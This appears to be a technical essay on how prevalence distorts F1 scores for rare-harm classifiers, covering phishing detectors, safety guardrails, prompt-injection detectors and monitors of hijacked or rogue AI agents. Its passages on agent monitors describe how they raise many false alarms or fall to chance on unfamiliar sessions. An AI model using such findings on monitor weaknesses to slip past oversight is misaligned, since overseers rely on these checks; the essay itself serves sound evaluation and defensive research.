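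The baseline F1 from flagging everything rises with prevalence, so it matters most on enriched test sets. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16.5% and 86.3% of the mixed test sets that Abbasi and colleagues found in earlier work on hijacked agents. Flagging everything would score 0.28 at the bottom of that range and 0.93 at the top. In the message example, where prevalence is 0.1%, the classifier's F1 of 0.15 is about 76 times the baseline. On a balanced set, the same classifier's F1 of 0.94 is only 1.4 times the baseline.

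### Why two classifiers can change places

As harmful items become rarer, F1 falls by a larger proportion for classifiers with many false alarms than for classifiers with few. Developers therefore can't rely on F1 from an enriched test set to choose between classifiers. The classifier from the message example can be compared with a stricter one that catches only 60% of harmful messages but flags just 0.05% of harmless ones.

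| Prevalence | Message classifier (recall 0.90, FPR 0.01) | Stricter classifier (recall 0.60, FPR 0.0005) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 1% | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 0.1% | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| 0.01% | 0.018 | 0.18 |

The stricter classifier has a clearly lower F1 on a balanced set and a clearly higher one at a prevalence of 0.1%. The order changes at about 1.8%, where both score 0.74. A developer who chose the classifier with the higher F1 on a balanced test set and deployed it on traffic with one harmful message in a thousand would get about a quarter of the rejected classifier's F1. In a million such messages, the stricter classifier would miss 300 more harmful ones and raise about 9,500 fewer false alarms.

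To see why the order changes, let ℓ be the number of harmful items per harmless one, π/(1 − π). The formula for F1 can be rearranged as

2/F1 = 1 + (FPR + ℓ) / (ℓ·R).

ℓ is the same for all classifiers on a given test set, so F1 ranks them by R/(FPR + ℓ). When harmful items are common, ℓ is much larger than any reasonable false-positive rate, and the ranking depends almost entirely on recall. When harmful items are very rare, ℓ is negligible and the ranking depends on R/FPR, which gives the same ranking as precision. R/FPR is 90 for the message classifier and 1,200 for the stricter one.

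Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?*, reach the same result geometrically. They find that as prevalence approaches zero, F1 ranks classifiers exactly as precision does and ignores recall, while near 100% it ranks them as recall does. This undermines the usual description of F1 as an even balance between the two. Giving recall a larger fixed weight would only delay the change, because every weighted version of the F-measure has the same two limits. However, F1 may not be close to the first limit at realistic prevalences. At a prevalence of 0.1%, ℓ is twice the stricter classifier's false-positive rate, so improving its recall would still raise its F1 considerably.

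Brabec and colleagues show that the F1 ranking of two classifiers can reverse as prevalence changes, and point out that researchers could exploit this by reporting F1 at a prevalence where their own method scores higher. They suggest replacing the single F1 figure with a graph of F1 against prevalence, so that readers can find the value for the prevalence in their own data.

### Phishing detectors at realistic base rates

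The largest of these experiments concerns phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords and card details. For *PhreshPhish*, Dalton, Pargi and colleagues (2025) collected about 617,000 web pages, 250,000 of them phishing. They trained detectors on the older pages and tested them on newer ones, after removing test pages that closely resembled training pages. Phishing pages made up 46% of this test set. The researchers then made the test set harder by adding genuine pages from frequently imitated brands, deleting near-duplicates and dropping some of the phishing pages that were easiest to recognise. Phishing pages made up 24% of the resulting benchmark.

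From this benchmark they made 975 smaller test sets with base rates (their term for prevalence) of 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% and 5%. Each set combined the genuine pages with a random sample of phishing pages. Sets with low base rates contain very few phishing pages, so the score from a single set is unreliable. The researchers therefore made 586 sets at 0.05% but only five at 5%, and averaged the scores.

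They compared four detectors: a linear model, a small neural network, a language model called GTE that they had fine-tuned on the training pages, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which received instructions but no training examples. They reported average precision, which summarises a detector's precision across all thresholds, and precision at 90% recall, which is its precision at the threshold where it catches nine in ten phishing pages. They didn't report F1, but F1 at 90% recall can be calculated from the precision. The table gives the results for three of the detectors; the small neural network's results were close to the linear model's.

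| Base rate | GTE: average precision | GTE: precision at 90% recall | GTE: F1 | Linear model: average precision | Linear model: precision at 90% recall | Linear model: F1 | Gemini: average precision | Gemini: precision at 90% recall | Gemini: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| 5% | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
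| 1% | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| 0.5% | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| 0.1% | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 0.05% | 0.61 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

At a base rate of 24%, the detectors have similar F1 scores, from 0.90 to 0.94. At 0.05%, GTE's F1 is more than five times the linear model's. The precision figures imply that, at this level of recall, GTE flags between 0.5% and 0.8% of genuine pages and the linear model flags about 3%. The enriched set contains too few genuine pages per phishing page for that difference to affect F1 much.

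The detectors rank the same by F1 in every row because the comparison fixes their recall at 90%. When recall is equal, the detector with the lowest false-positive rate has the highest F1 at any base rate, so a change in base rate can reorder only classifiers whose recall differs. The choice of measure does affect the ranking, since Gemini is last of the three on average precision at every base rate but second on precision at 90% recall.

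All the sets at the lower base rates use the same genuine pages and draw their phishing pages from the same pool. This isolates the effect of prevalence, but it relies on the assumption that recall and false-positive rates are stable, so the experiment cannot test whether they would hold on live browsing.

Dalton and colleagues attribute most of the strong results in earlier phishing research to unrealistically high base rates. Their figures don't suggest that F1 is a lenient measure of detectors for rare harms. At a base rate of 0.05%, GTE catches nine phishing pages in ten and wrongly flags fewer than one genuine page in a hundred, yet its F1 is 0.16. Its F1 reaches 0.94 only when phishing pages are nearly 500 times as common.

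## Do benchmark F1 scores flatter safety classifiers?

A safety classifier usually gets a higher F1 on a benchmark than it would on live traffic, because harmful items make up about half of many test sets but a much smaller share of the messages most services handle. But some benchmarks contain harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, which lower the score by causing more false alarms than everyday messages would.

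### How much of each test set is harmful?

Papers on safety classifiers mostly compare them by F1. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which introduces a family of classifiers from Alibaba, opens with a chart of average F1 scores, and its tables for English prompts and responses give only F1. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) also uses F1 for the main comparison of its classifier, LR-GUARD, and puts the false-positive rates in appendices.

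Other papers give false alarms more prominence. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists F1 scores for 18 classifiers and plots their false-positive and false-negative rates. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) treats F1 and the false-positive rate as equally important. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) ranks ten classifiers by accuracy and lists the false-positive rate as a secondary measure.

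Some of these papers state what share of their test items is harmful. Where a paper doesn't, readers can work it out from a classifier's precision P, recall R and false-positive rate on the test set. P/(1 − P) is the number of true positives per false positive, so

π/(1 − π) = (FPR/R) × P/(1 − P).

The next table gives the harmful share for several common test sets, along with the always-flag baseline from the previous section.

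| Test set | Contents | Harmful share | Always-flag baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | Real conversations with a chatbot | 7% | 0.13 |
| WildGuardTest | Synthetic prompts, some in disguised form | 44% | 0.61 |
| XSTest | Prompts for detecting over-cautious refusals | 44% | 0.62 |
| TRACE, responses | Chatbot answers | 45% | 0.62 |
| TRACE, reasoning traces | Text that a model writes before its answer | 46% | 0.63 |
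| PIDS-Bench, held-out test | Attempts to override a model's instructions, and ordinary requests | 53% | 0.69 |
| Aegis2.0 | Prompts covering many kinds of risk | 54% | 0.70 |
| TRACE, prompts | User requests | 53–57% | 0.70–0.73 |
| Young's test set | Attacks on chatbots and ordinary requests | 65% | 0.79 |
| WildJailbreak | Disguised requests | 90% | 0.95 |
| SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench prompts | Harmful requests only | 100% | 1.00 |

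TRACE has a range for its share of harmful prompts because 57% of its distinct prompts are harmful, but one classifier's published rates imply a share of 53% among the items the researchers scored.

Most of these shares result from how the evaluators assembled the data. Wu and colleagues took 1% of the prompts from each of 20 groups in two existing collections, so the share of harmful prompts depends on the size of those collections. They then generated responses with four models, including two that had been altered to refuse fewer harmful requests. The 45% of responses that are harmful therefore does not indicate how often an ordinary chatbot gives a harmful answer.

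The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives its largest model an average F1 of 0.900 on English prompts across seven test sets. Two of these, SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, contain no harmless prompts, so they can only measure recall. The model scored 0.995 on one and 1.00 on the other, but a program that flagged every prompt would have scored 1.00 on both. The model's average over the other five sets is 0.861.

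Switching between two modes also raises Qwen3Guard's average. The classifier sorts items into safe, controversial and unsafe, and counts controversial items as harmful in strict mode and harmless in loose mode. According to a note under the table, the average uses whichever mode scored higher on each test set. With one mode throughout, it would be 0.862 (strict) or 0.863 (loose), slightly below the 0.870 of PolyGuard, a rival classifier in the same table.

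The Qwen team has a reason to offer two modes, since test sets follow different definitions of harm and a customer could choose the mode closest to its own policy. But a customer would have to choose before seeing the results. The modes differ most on ToxicChat, where loose mode scores 0.83 and strict mode 0.69, and on the first version of Aegis, where loose mode scores 0.76 and strict mode 0.91. ToxicChat may follow a narrower definition of harm, or strict mode's extra false alarms may lower F1 more there because so few of the conversations are harmful. Readers would need the false-positive rates to tell which explanation is right.

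### One classifier on five test sets

Islam and colleagues do publish those rates, so readers can compare one classifier's performance across test sets. The next table shows one of their several versions of LR-GUARD, the one trained on data from the WildGuard project. The last column shows the F1 that the same recall and false-positive rate would give if 1% of items were harmful, calculated with the formula from the previous section.

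| Test set | Harmful share | F1 | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 7% | 0.70 | 0.91 | 5.3% | 0.25 |
| WildGuardTest | 44% | 0.89 | 0.87 | 6.1% | 0.22 |
| XSTest | 44% | 0.95 | 0.96 | 4.0% | 0.32 |
| Aegis2.0 | 54% | 0.82 | 0.94 | 40.1% | 0.05 |
| WildJailbreak | 90% | 0.98 | 0.97 | 9.0% | 0.18 |

LR-GUARD's lowest F1 is on ToxicChat, even though its false-positive rate was lower only on XSTest. Its highest F1 is on WildJailbreak, where it wrongly flagged 9% of the harmless prompts and beat the always-flag baseline by only 0.03. On Aegis2.0 it flagged two in five harmless prompts and still had an F1 of 0.82. WildGuard's labellers might have called some of those prompts harmful, as they may be borderline cases, but a developer who follows the Aegis2.0 definition would still have to deal with the false alarms.

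The Aegis2.0 results also show how an enriched test set can favour the wrong classifier. On that set, LR-GUARD has an F1 of 0.82 when trained on WildGuard data and 0.79 when trained on ToxicChat. The ToxicChat version catches fewer harmful prompts (72% instead of 94%) but flags only 12.4% of the harmless ones. At these rates, it would have the higher F1 on any test set with less than 44% harmful items. At 10% prevalence, it would score 0.51 and the WildGuard version 0.34.

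### Is F1 a reliable indicator?

Wu and colleagues define F1 alongside the two error rates and call it "a reliable indicator of safety judgment correctness". They reason that a classifier with a high score both blocks unsafe content and lets safe content through. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a benchmark unrelated to the PolyGuard classifier, makes a similar case for F1 as a single measure of safety and permissiveness. It also uses F1 because many commercial classifiers return only a label, so researchers can't measure their performance at other thresholds.

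The results in *TRACE* support this defence only for high scores. LlamaGuard-2 and LlamaGuard-3-8B have almost the same F1 on reasoning traces (0.637 and 0.631), but Wu and colleagues report that they make opposite errors. LlamaGuard-2 has a much higher false-positive rate than false-negative rate, while LlamaGuard-3-8B mostly errs by letting harmful text through. A company could reasonably want one and reject the other. Both scores are also about equal to the 0.63 that a program would get by flagging everything.

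Six of the 18 classifiers scored below that baseline on reasoning traces. A classifier that scores this low may still have skill, as the previous section explained, but we can't learn much from the score about what the classifier does.

High scores are more informative, and some algebra shows by how much. If ℓ is the number of harmful items per harmless one, the formula for F1 can be rearranged as

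FPR = ℓ × (2R/F1 − 1 − R).

For a fixed F1, the false-positive rate is highest when recall is 1 and recall is lowest when there are no false alarms. This gives two limits:

**highest possible FPR = 2ℓ(1 − F1)/F1**

**lowest possible recall = F1/(2 − F1).**

An F1 score limits the false-positive rate only if it is above the score a classifier would get by flagging everything. At or below that baseline, the false-positive rate could be as high as 100%. The best classifier on reasoning traces, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, has an F1 of 0.843. On the test set, that score implies a recall of at least 73% and a false-positive rate of at most 32%. Its actual recall is 86%, and its actual false-positive rate is 16%.

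These limits are too loose to help much when harmful content is rare. On a balanced test set, a classifier with an F1 of 0.95 can have any false-positive rate from 0 to 10.5%. If 0.1% of live traffic is harmful, the classifier's precision would be 1 with no false positives, but below 0.01 with a false-positive rate of 10.5%.

*ExpGuard* (2026), a paper on moderating financial, medical and legal content, calls F1 a robust summary of balanced performance, but it also reports that its classifier catches 86.2% of harmful prompts when the threshold is set to flag 1% of harmless ones. These two rates are easier to apply than F1, because a reader can use them to calculate a precision of 0.47 at 1% prevalence and 0.08 at 0.1%. The calculation assumes that the harmless prompts in the test resemble those in the reader's traffic.

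### PIDS-Bench: a high F1 and many false alarms

Shire and Kim tested how well detectors of prompt injection work when harmless prompts look different from those in the main test set. In prompt injection, someone adds text to a model's input to override its instructions. The researchers trained three detectors: a linear model that counts words and word pairs, and two neural networks, DistilBERT and DeBERTa. The main test set had 3,918 held-out prompts, 53% of them attacks.

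The researchers also collected 1,472 harmless prompts that discuss security, instructions or the behaviour of AI models. They used a topic filter to select 872 from three public collections and wrote the other 600 themselves. A second annotator, who could not see the original labels or the detectors' output, relabelled 200 of the prompts and agreed about whether they were harmless in all but one case. Labelling mistakes therefore can't explain the results in the next table.

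| Detector | F1, held-out test | FPR, held-out test | FPR, prompts from public collections | FPR, prompts the researchers wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.966 | 5.1% | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 2.5% | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| DeBERTa | 0.988 | 1.2% | 31.4% | 48.1% |

DeBERTa has a nearly perfect F1 but flags about a third of the harmless prompts from public collections. A higher threshold would reduce these false alarms, so Shire and Kim tried thresholds across the whole range. In five training runs, no threshold for any detector kept F1 on the held-out test at 0.95 or more while flagging at most 10% of the public-collection prompts. The lowest false-alarm rates on those prompts with F1 at 0.95 or more averaged 23% for DeBERTa, 24% for the linear model and 28% for DistilBERT.

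DeBERTa gave 32% of the harmless security-related prompts a score of at least 0.9 out of 1, so they were far above the threshold. Raising the threshold enough to let most of these prompts through would also let through too many attacks.

Shire and Kim then added 419 hard negatives to the training data. After retraining, DeBERTa flagged 0.1% of the prompts the researchers had written, down from 48.1%. But it still flagged 31.0% of those from public collections, almost the same as before. Its F1 on the held-out test went from 0.988 to 0.989, so anyone who looked only at F1 would have missed both the improvement and its limits.

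This result is a reason to be cautious about LR-GUARD's low false-positive rate on XSTest, which contains harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "How can I not bomb the test at school?" *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes generating harmless training prompts modelled on XSTest's ten categories. The version of LR-GUARD trained on the WildGuard data flags 4.0% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 5.3% in ToxicChat's real conversations. It may have learned to recognise this style of hard negative without becoming equally good at others.

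The false-positive rate of 31% is not an estimate of what users would experience. Shire and Kim describe the security-related prompts as a stress test and say that predicting everyday false alarms would require knowing how often such prompts occur. If a share s of a service's harmless prompts resembled those from the public collections and the rest resembled the held-out test, DeBERTa's overall rate would be

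FPR = 1.2% × (1 − s) + 31.4% × s.

The rate would double to 2.4% if s were about 4%. A general chatbot might get fewer such prompts than that, and a help desk for programmers might get many more.

Shire and Kim calculated from the ordinary held-out test that DeBERTa's precision falls sharply when attacks are rare. Precision is 0.893 with 9 harmless prompts per attack, 0.431 with 99, and 0.070 with 999. The corresponding F1 scores are roughly 0.94, 0.60 and 0.13.

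Shire and Kim say aggregate F1 concealed the false alarms on security-related prompts, but the false-positive rate on the held-out test was 1.2%, which looks just as reassuring as an F1 of 0.988. The researchers found the problem by testing different harmless prompts, and a different measure on the old test set would not have revealed it. Readers can, however, predict the fall in precision from the held-out false-positive rate.

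### Detectors of hijacked agents

Abbasi and colleagues found similar problems across a research area in their October 2026 study of hijacked AI agents, cited in the previous section. They audited eleven evaluations of detectors that examine the record of an agent's actions. Attack shares ranged from 16% to 86% across the evaluations, but none of them varied its own share, and only four reported a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold.

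They then ran their own tests at controlled attack rates. The detector described in the previous section, a logistic regression, had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning it scored a randomly chosen attacked session above a randomly chosen harmless one 87.9% of the time. When 2% of sessions were attacked, its precision at a threshold fixed on the training data was 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for each true one.

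Like the detector's F1, that precision depended heavily on which harmless sessions were in the test. It was 0.117 when all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 0.039 when all were hard negatives. Replacing ordinary sessions with hard negatives reduced precision as much as lowering the attack rate from 2% to about 0.6% would have. Abbasi and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers describe the mix of harmless items next to every precision figure and report a false-positive rate for each type.

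Another of their detectors, which read the full text of each session, reached an AUROC of 0.999 and raised no false alarms on 825 harmless sessions. But the benchmark's synthetic sessions contained clues that had nothing to do with hijacking. For example, "2026" appeared in 74% of the ordinary training sessions and only 5% of the attacked ones. On sessions from a different benchmark, the detector's AUROC was 0.52, about what random guessing would give. All the other detectors the researchers had trained on the first benchmark also did no better than chance on the second.

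A released monitor that had not been trained on either benchmark did much better on the second one, with an AUROC of 0.93. It uses a language model to judge whether each of the agent's actions serves the user's request. With its standard decision rule and an openly available model, it flagged 90% of the hijacked sessions and 17% of the harmless ones. At an attack rate of 2%, its precision would be 0.096, so most of its alerts would still be false.

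Young found that general safety classifiers performed much worse on unfamiliar data. Qwen3Guard's accuracy was 91.0% on prompts from public datasets but 33.8% on 145 prompts that Young had created. He suspects that its training data included public benchmark prompts. The comparison doesn't test this cleanly, because the new prompts used subtler methods and more of them were harmful (135 of 145, compared with 800 of the 1,300 public prompts). A classifier that flagged every prompt as harmful would have improved its accuracy from 62% to 93%. The drop therefore shows that Qwen3Guard missed many of the new harmful prompts, whether because they were unfamiliar or because they were harder. Young's test included only ten new harmless prompts, too few to give a reliable rate of false alarms on new material.

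### The case for enriched test sets

Evaluators have good reason to use test sets enriched with harmful items. At a prevalence of 0.1%, they would have to label about a million random messages to find 1,000 harmful ones, while an enriched set can provide the same number with a few thousand labels. With 1,000 harmful items, a test can measure a recall of 0.90 to within about two percentage points. A random sample of 10,000 messages would contain about ten harmful ones, which would leave a margin of error of nearly twenty points.

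Small enriched sets measure false alarms poorly, however, because they contain few harmless items. In Abbasi and colleagues' study, the text-reading detector raised no false alarms on 825 harmless sessions, but the 95% upper bound on its false-positive rate was still 0.4%. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.4% would mean a precision of only about 0.16. Adding harmless items solves this problem, and they are easy to find when nearly all traffic is harmless.

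Even a moderate increase in the share of harmless items makes a poor classifier easier to spot from its F1 score. In *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that watch AI agents for rogue behaviour, 8.1% of the test items are positive. A monitor that matches fixed patterns caught 86% of them but also flagged 78% of the harmless items. Another monitor, which uses a language model as a judge, caught 95.4% and flagged 5.6%. On a balanced test set, their F1 scores would be 0.65 and 0.95, and a reader might think the pattern matcher was mediocre but usable. At 8.1%, the scores are 0.16 and 0.74, and the pattern matcher barely beats the 0.15 that a classifier would get by flagging everything. *StepShield* calls this base rate realistic, but if only one item in a thousand were positive, even the better monitor's precision would fall from 0.60 to 0.02.

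Enriched sets can also rank similar classifiers correctly. In PIDS-Bench, the three detectors that Shire and Kim trained on the same data rank in the same order by F1 and by false-positive rate on the held-out test. Of the three, DeBERTa also has the fewest false alarms on prompts from public collections. The ranking is less dependable for classifiers with different origins. ProtectAI's existing detector had an F1 of 0.904 on the held-out test but flagged only 8.3% of the public-collection prompts, about a quarter of DeBERTa's rate. Shire and Kim caution against comparing the two groups directly, because they trained their own detectors on PIDS-Bench data and used the others as released.

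Finally, hard negatives can make a benchmark harsher than real use. The version of LR-GUARD trained on Aegis2.0 is a good test because it was trained on neither WildGuardTest's synthetic prompts nor ToxicChat's real conversations. It flagged 17.9% of the harmless prompts in WildGuardTest and 4.4% of those in ToxicChat. Its F1 was still higher on WildGuardTest, at 0.83, where 44% of prompts are harmful, than on ToxicChat, at 0.71, where 7% are.

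Combining the recall and false-positive rate from WildGuardTest with ToxicChat's prevalence gives a predicted F1 of 0.42 on ToxicChat. The actual F1 was 0.71, between that prediction and the 0.83 measured on WildGuardTest. The WildGuardTest F1 therefore overestimated performance on ToxicChat, even though the classifier's false-positive rate was higher on WildGuardTest. For rarer harms, prevalence affects F1 far more than the choice of harmless prompts does. At a prevalence of 0.1%, this classifier's F1 would be about 0.01 with the WildGuardTest rates and 0.04 with the ToxicChat rates.

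## What trade between missed harm and false alarms does F1 assume?

A developer who picks the threshold with the highest F1 also decides, perhaps unknowingly, how many false alarms to accept for each extra harmful message caught. That number is close to one for an excellent classifier. It is higher when the classifier's best possible F1 is lower, whether because the classifier is weak or because harmful messages are rare.

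In *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, Husain and Saha (2026) show how developers tune thresholds this way. They ran six commercial models on 100 logs from an apartment-leasing agent. Each model returned a probability that a log contained an error, and they replaced the default threshold of 0.50 with the one that gave the best F1. They also warn against maximising F1 blindly. For an automatic alert, they would want both precision and recall to be at least 80%, which three of the six models could reach.

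### Why the best threshold is half the best F1

Lipton and colleagues worked out which items a classifier should flag to get the highest possible F1. Take a small group of messages with the same score, of which h are harmful and s are harmless, and suppose the classifier already treats all other messages in the best way. There are two options for the group:

- Flagging it adds h true positives and s false positives, so F1 = 2(TP + h) / (2TP + 2h + FP + s + FN).
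- Letting it through adds h false negatives, so F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN + h).

Multiplying out, flagging is at least as good when h(TP + FP + FN) + h² ≥ s·TP. The h² term is negligible for a small group, which leaves

**h/s ≥ TP / (TP + FP + FN) = J.**

The left side is the odds that a message with this score is harmful. The right side is the Jaccard index of the best rule. If the scores are calibrated, meaning that 20% of the messages with a score of 0.2 are harmful, and so on, the odds are p/(1 − p) for a message with score p. Since J = F1/(2 − F1), the condition becomes

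**p ≥ F1/2,**

where F1 is the highest value the classifier can reach at any threshold.

A group exactly at the threshold has 1/J harmless messages for each harmful one, so the developer accepts 1/J false alarms to catch one more harmful message.

| Best attainable F1 | Threshold | False alarms accepted for one more catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 3 |
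| 0.151 | 0.076 | 12 |
| 0.018 | 0.009 | 110 |

The threshold cannot exceed 0.5, because F1 cannot exceed 1. Maximising F1 therefore never gives a false alarm more weight than a miss, even if each false alarm locks somebody out of an account.

F1 also penalizes false alarms less, relative to missed harm, as the classifier gets worse. If the classifier in the message example could do no better than its F1 of 0.151, its developer would maximize F1 by flagging every message with at least a 7.6% chance of being harmful. If its best F1 were 0.80, the developer would let through a message with a 30% chance. A classifier with no information gives every message a score equal to the prevalence, π. Half the always-flag baseline is π/(1 + π), which is slightly lower than π, so this classifier does best by flagging everything.

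The decision about one message also depends on the other messages. Lipton and colleagues give the example of an item with a 10% chance of being positive. The rule that maximizes F1 flags it if no other item in the batch has a higher probability. But if the batch is large and all the others have a probability of 50%, the best F1 is about 2/3, the threshold is about 1/3, and the rule does not flag the item.

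Puthiya Parambath, Usunier and Grandvalet (2015), in *Optimizing Pseudo-Linear Performance Measures*, proved a related result that holds for any data set and any family of classifiers. Maximising F1 is equivalent to minimising a weighted sum of errors in which each miss has weight 1 − F1/2 and each false alarm has weight F1/2, where F1 is again the best attainable value. That value isn't known in advance, so their method trains classifiers at a range of weights and keeps the one with the highest F1. This reverses the usual order, in which the weights determine which classifier is best.

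### Thresholds carried over from a balanced test set

The number of false alarms per extra catch can be far higher if a developer tunes the threshold on an enriched test set and then keeps it for live traffic. Suppose the best F1 on a balanced test set is 0.95. J is then 0.905, so messages at the threshold include about 1.1 harmless ones for each harmful one. At a prevalence of 0.1%, live traffic has 999 harmless messages for each harmful one, where the test set had one. If the mix within each class is unchanged, messages at the same threshold now include about 1,100 harmless ones for each harmful one. The developer never chose that ratio, though it might suit a search for bomb threats.

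Tuning the threshold on a sample of rare-harm traffic creates a different problem, because a single item can determine the result. Lipton and colleagues considered a developer who picks the threshold with the highest F1 on labelled data, using a model whose scores carry no information about which items are harmful. In theory, the developer should flag everything. But if the highest-scoring item happens to be harmful, flagging only that item can give a higher F1 on the sample. At a prevalence of 0.1%, it does so for any sample smaller than about a million items. In their simulations, which used a million items per run, the chosen threshold went from flagging almost everything to flagging almost nothing as prevalence fell.

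### Platypuses in the medical literature

Lipton and colleagues saw the effect of low thresholds in a system that labels biomedical articles by subject. The system used each article's title and abstract to predict which of 26,853 subject terms applied. To save computing time, the researchers compressed the text data, which can erase the signal from very rare words. The model therefore had almost no useful information for predicting some rare subjects.

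They then chose thresholds to maximise macro F1, the average of the individual labels' F1 scores. The system applied several very rare labels, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test articles.

| Label | Times predicted | Best F1 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 2,346 | 0.916 | 0.458 |
| Middle Aged | 1,028 | 0.751 | 0.376 |
| Penicillanic Acid | 1,064 | 0.0009 | 0.0004 |
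| Platypus | 980 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 |

At the Platypus threshold, the system accepts about 4,300 wrong labels for one more correct one. Nobody would use a single classifier with an F1 of 0.0005, but an average over thousands of labels can hide such a low score. The researchers found no such irregularities when they maximised micro F1, which pools the decisions for all labels before calculating one score. Micro F1 has the opposite weakness, since performance on rare labels hardly affects it. A safety classifier with separate thresholds for many categories of harm could have either problem.

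### Setting the threshold from costs

The usual alternative is to decide how bad each error is and derive the threshold from that. Suppose a miss costs M and a false alarm costs A. For a message with probability p of being harmful, flagging has an expected cost of (1 − p)A and letting it through has an expected cost of pM. Flagging is the cheaper option when

**p ≥ A / (A + M).**

The threshold depends only on how bad a missed harmful message is relative to a false alarm. A better classifier sorts messages above and below the threshold more accurately but doesn't change it.

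The next table describes an invented classifier with calibrated scores. It sorts a million messages, 1,000 of them harmful, into six groups.

| Score | Messages | Harmful | F1 if the classifier flags this group and those above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 400 | 360 | 0.51 |
| 0.50 | 400 | 200 | 0.62 |
| 0.20 | 1,000 | 200 | 0.54 |
| 0.05 | 3,000 | 150 | 0.31 |
| 0.01 | 6,000 | 60 | 0.16 |
| 0.00003 | 989,200 | 30 | 0.002 |

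The best F1 is 0.62, so the threshold is half that, 0.31, and the classifier flags the top two groups. It catches 560 harmful messages, misses 440 and raises 240 false alarms.

Now suppose the harmful messages are threats of mass violence and each flag sends a message to a human reviewer. The company considers one missed threat as bad as 1,000 needless reviews, which puts the threshold at about 0.001. The classifier should then flag the top five groups. It misses 30 threats, and reviewers read 9,830 harmless messages. Together, these errors are as bad as about 40,000 needless reviews, compared with 440,000 at the F1 threshold.

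Suppose instead that the harmful messages are insults and each flag automatically suspends the sender's account. If the company considers a wrongful suspension as bad as four missed insults, the threshold is 0.80 and the classifier should flag only the top group. It then wrongly suspends 40 accounts instead of 240, but misses 200 more insults. The total harm, measured in missed insults, falls from 1,400 to 800. A developer who maximises F1 would never choose a threshold of 0.80, however good the classifier is.

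Hand and colleagues describe a different cost measure for card fraud, which includes the cost of investigating every flagged transaction, even the fraudulent ones. If a miss costs k times as much as an investigation, the classifier should flag a transaction when its probability of fraud is at least 1/k.

### What if nobody knows the costs?

It is hard to put a number on how bad each kind of error is. Hand and Christen report in *A note on using the F-measure for evaluating data linkage algorithms* that doctors find it very difficult to weigh a missed disease against a false diagnosis, and that the problem is hard even in finance, where both errors can be measured in money. Putting a number on a missed threat of violence is unlikely to be easier. This difficulty is probably part of F1's appeal, since F1 seems to require no such judgement.

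But a rough range of costs is often enough. In the threat example, the company flags the same 10,800 messages if it considers one missed threat as bad as anywhere from 99 to more than 30,000 needless reviews. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) build on this idea in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, starting from the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcomes (1 or 0). For a decision-maker who sets the threshold from the costs, this score equals the average cost of errors over all possible cost ratios, including absurd ones. Their version averages only over ratios that the user considers plausible.

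They tested it on models that predict breast cancer risk. Doctors disagree about how high a woman's risk should be before she takes a preventive drug, with proposals ranging from 1.66% to 3%. The researchers adapted one model for decisions near 2%. The adapted model had the worst ordinary Brier score of the four they compared (0.0415, against 0.0263 for the others, where lower is better), but the best score over the disputed range (0.00055, against 0.00066).

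Flores and colleagues also used a language model to survey the measures used in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy, which treats the two errors as equally bad, was the most common measure at two of the conferences, appearing in more than half of the papers on binary classifiers. Fewer than 15% of the papers used the Brier score or similar measures.

Medical researchers often report net benefit, which they calculate for one value of A/M at a time. It equals (true positives − A/M × false positives) / people tested. In the threat example, flagging the top five groups gives a net benefit equivalent to about 960 caught threats per million messages, and the F1 threshold gives 560. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends such a measure and criticises F1 as improper at most thresholds that matter in medicine, meaning that a model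 can score better by giving wrong probabilities. If the threat classifier divided all its scores by 400 and the company kept its threshold of 0.001, F1 would rise from 0.16 to 0.62, although 410 more threats would get through.

All these methods need accurate probabilities. A classifier trained on a balanced data set will usually overstate the chance of harm in live traffic, so its developer has to correct the scores before using a threshold based on how serious each type of error is. Alternatively, the developer can try different thresholds on a representative labelled sample and add up the errors, weighted by their seriousness.

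### Does F-beta solve the problem?

F-beta is the weighted version of F1 that van Rijsbergen designed for users who attach β times as much importance to recall as to precision:

Fβ = (1 + β²)TP / ((1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP).

Chzhen (2019), in *Optimal rates for F-score binary classification*, extended the threshold result to any β. With the usual definition of Fβ, the best threshold is

**p ≥ Fβ / (1 + β²),**

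where Fβ is again the highest attainable value. The maximum threshold is therefore 0.2 for β = 2 and 0.8 for β = 0.5. A developer can now treat false alarms as worse than misses, which F1 does not allow.

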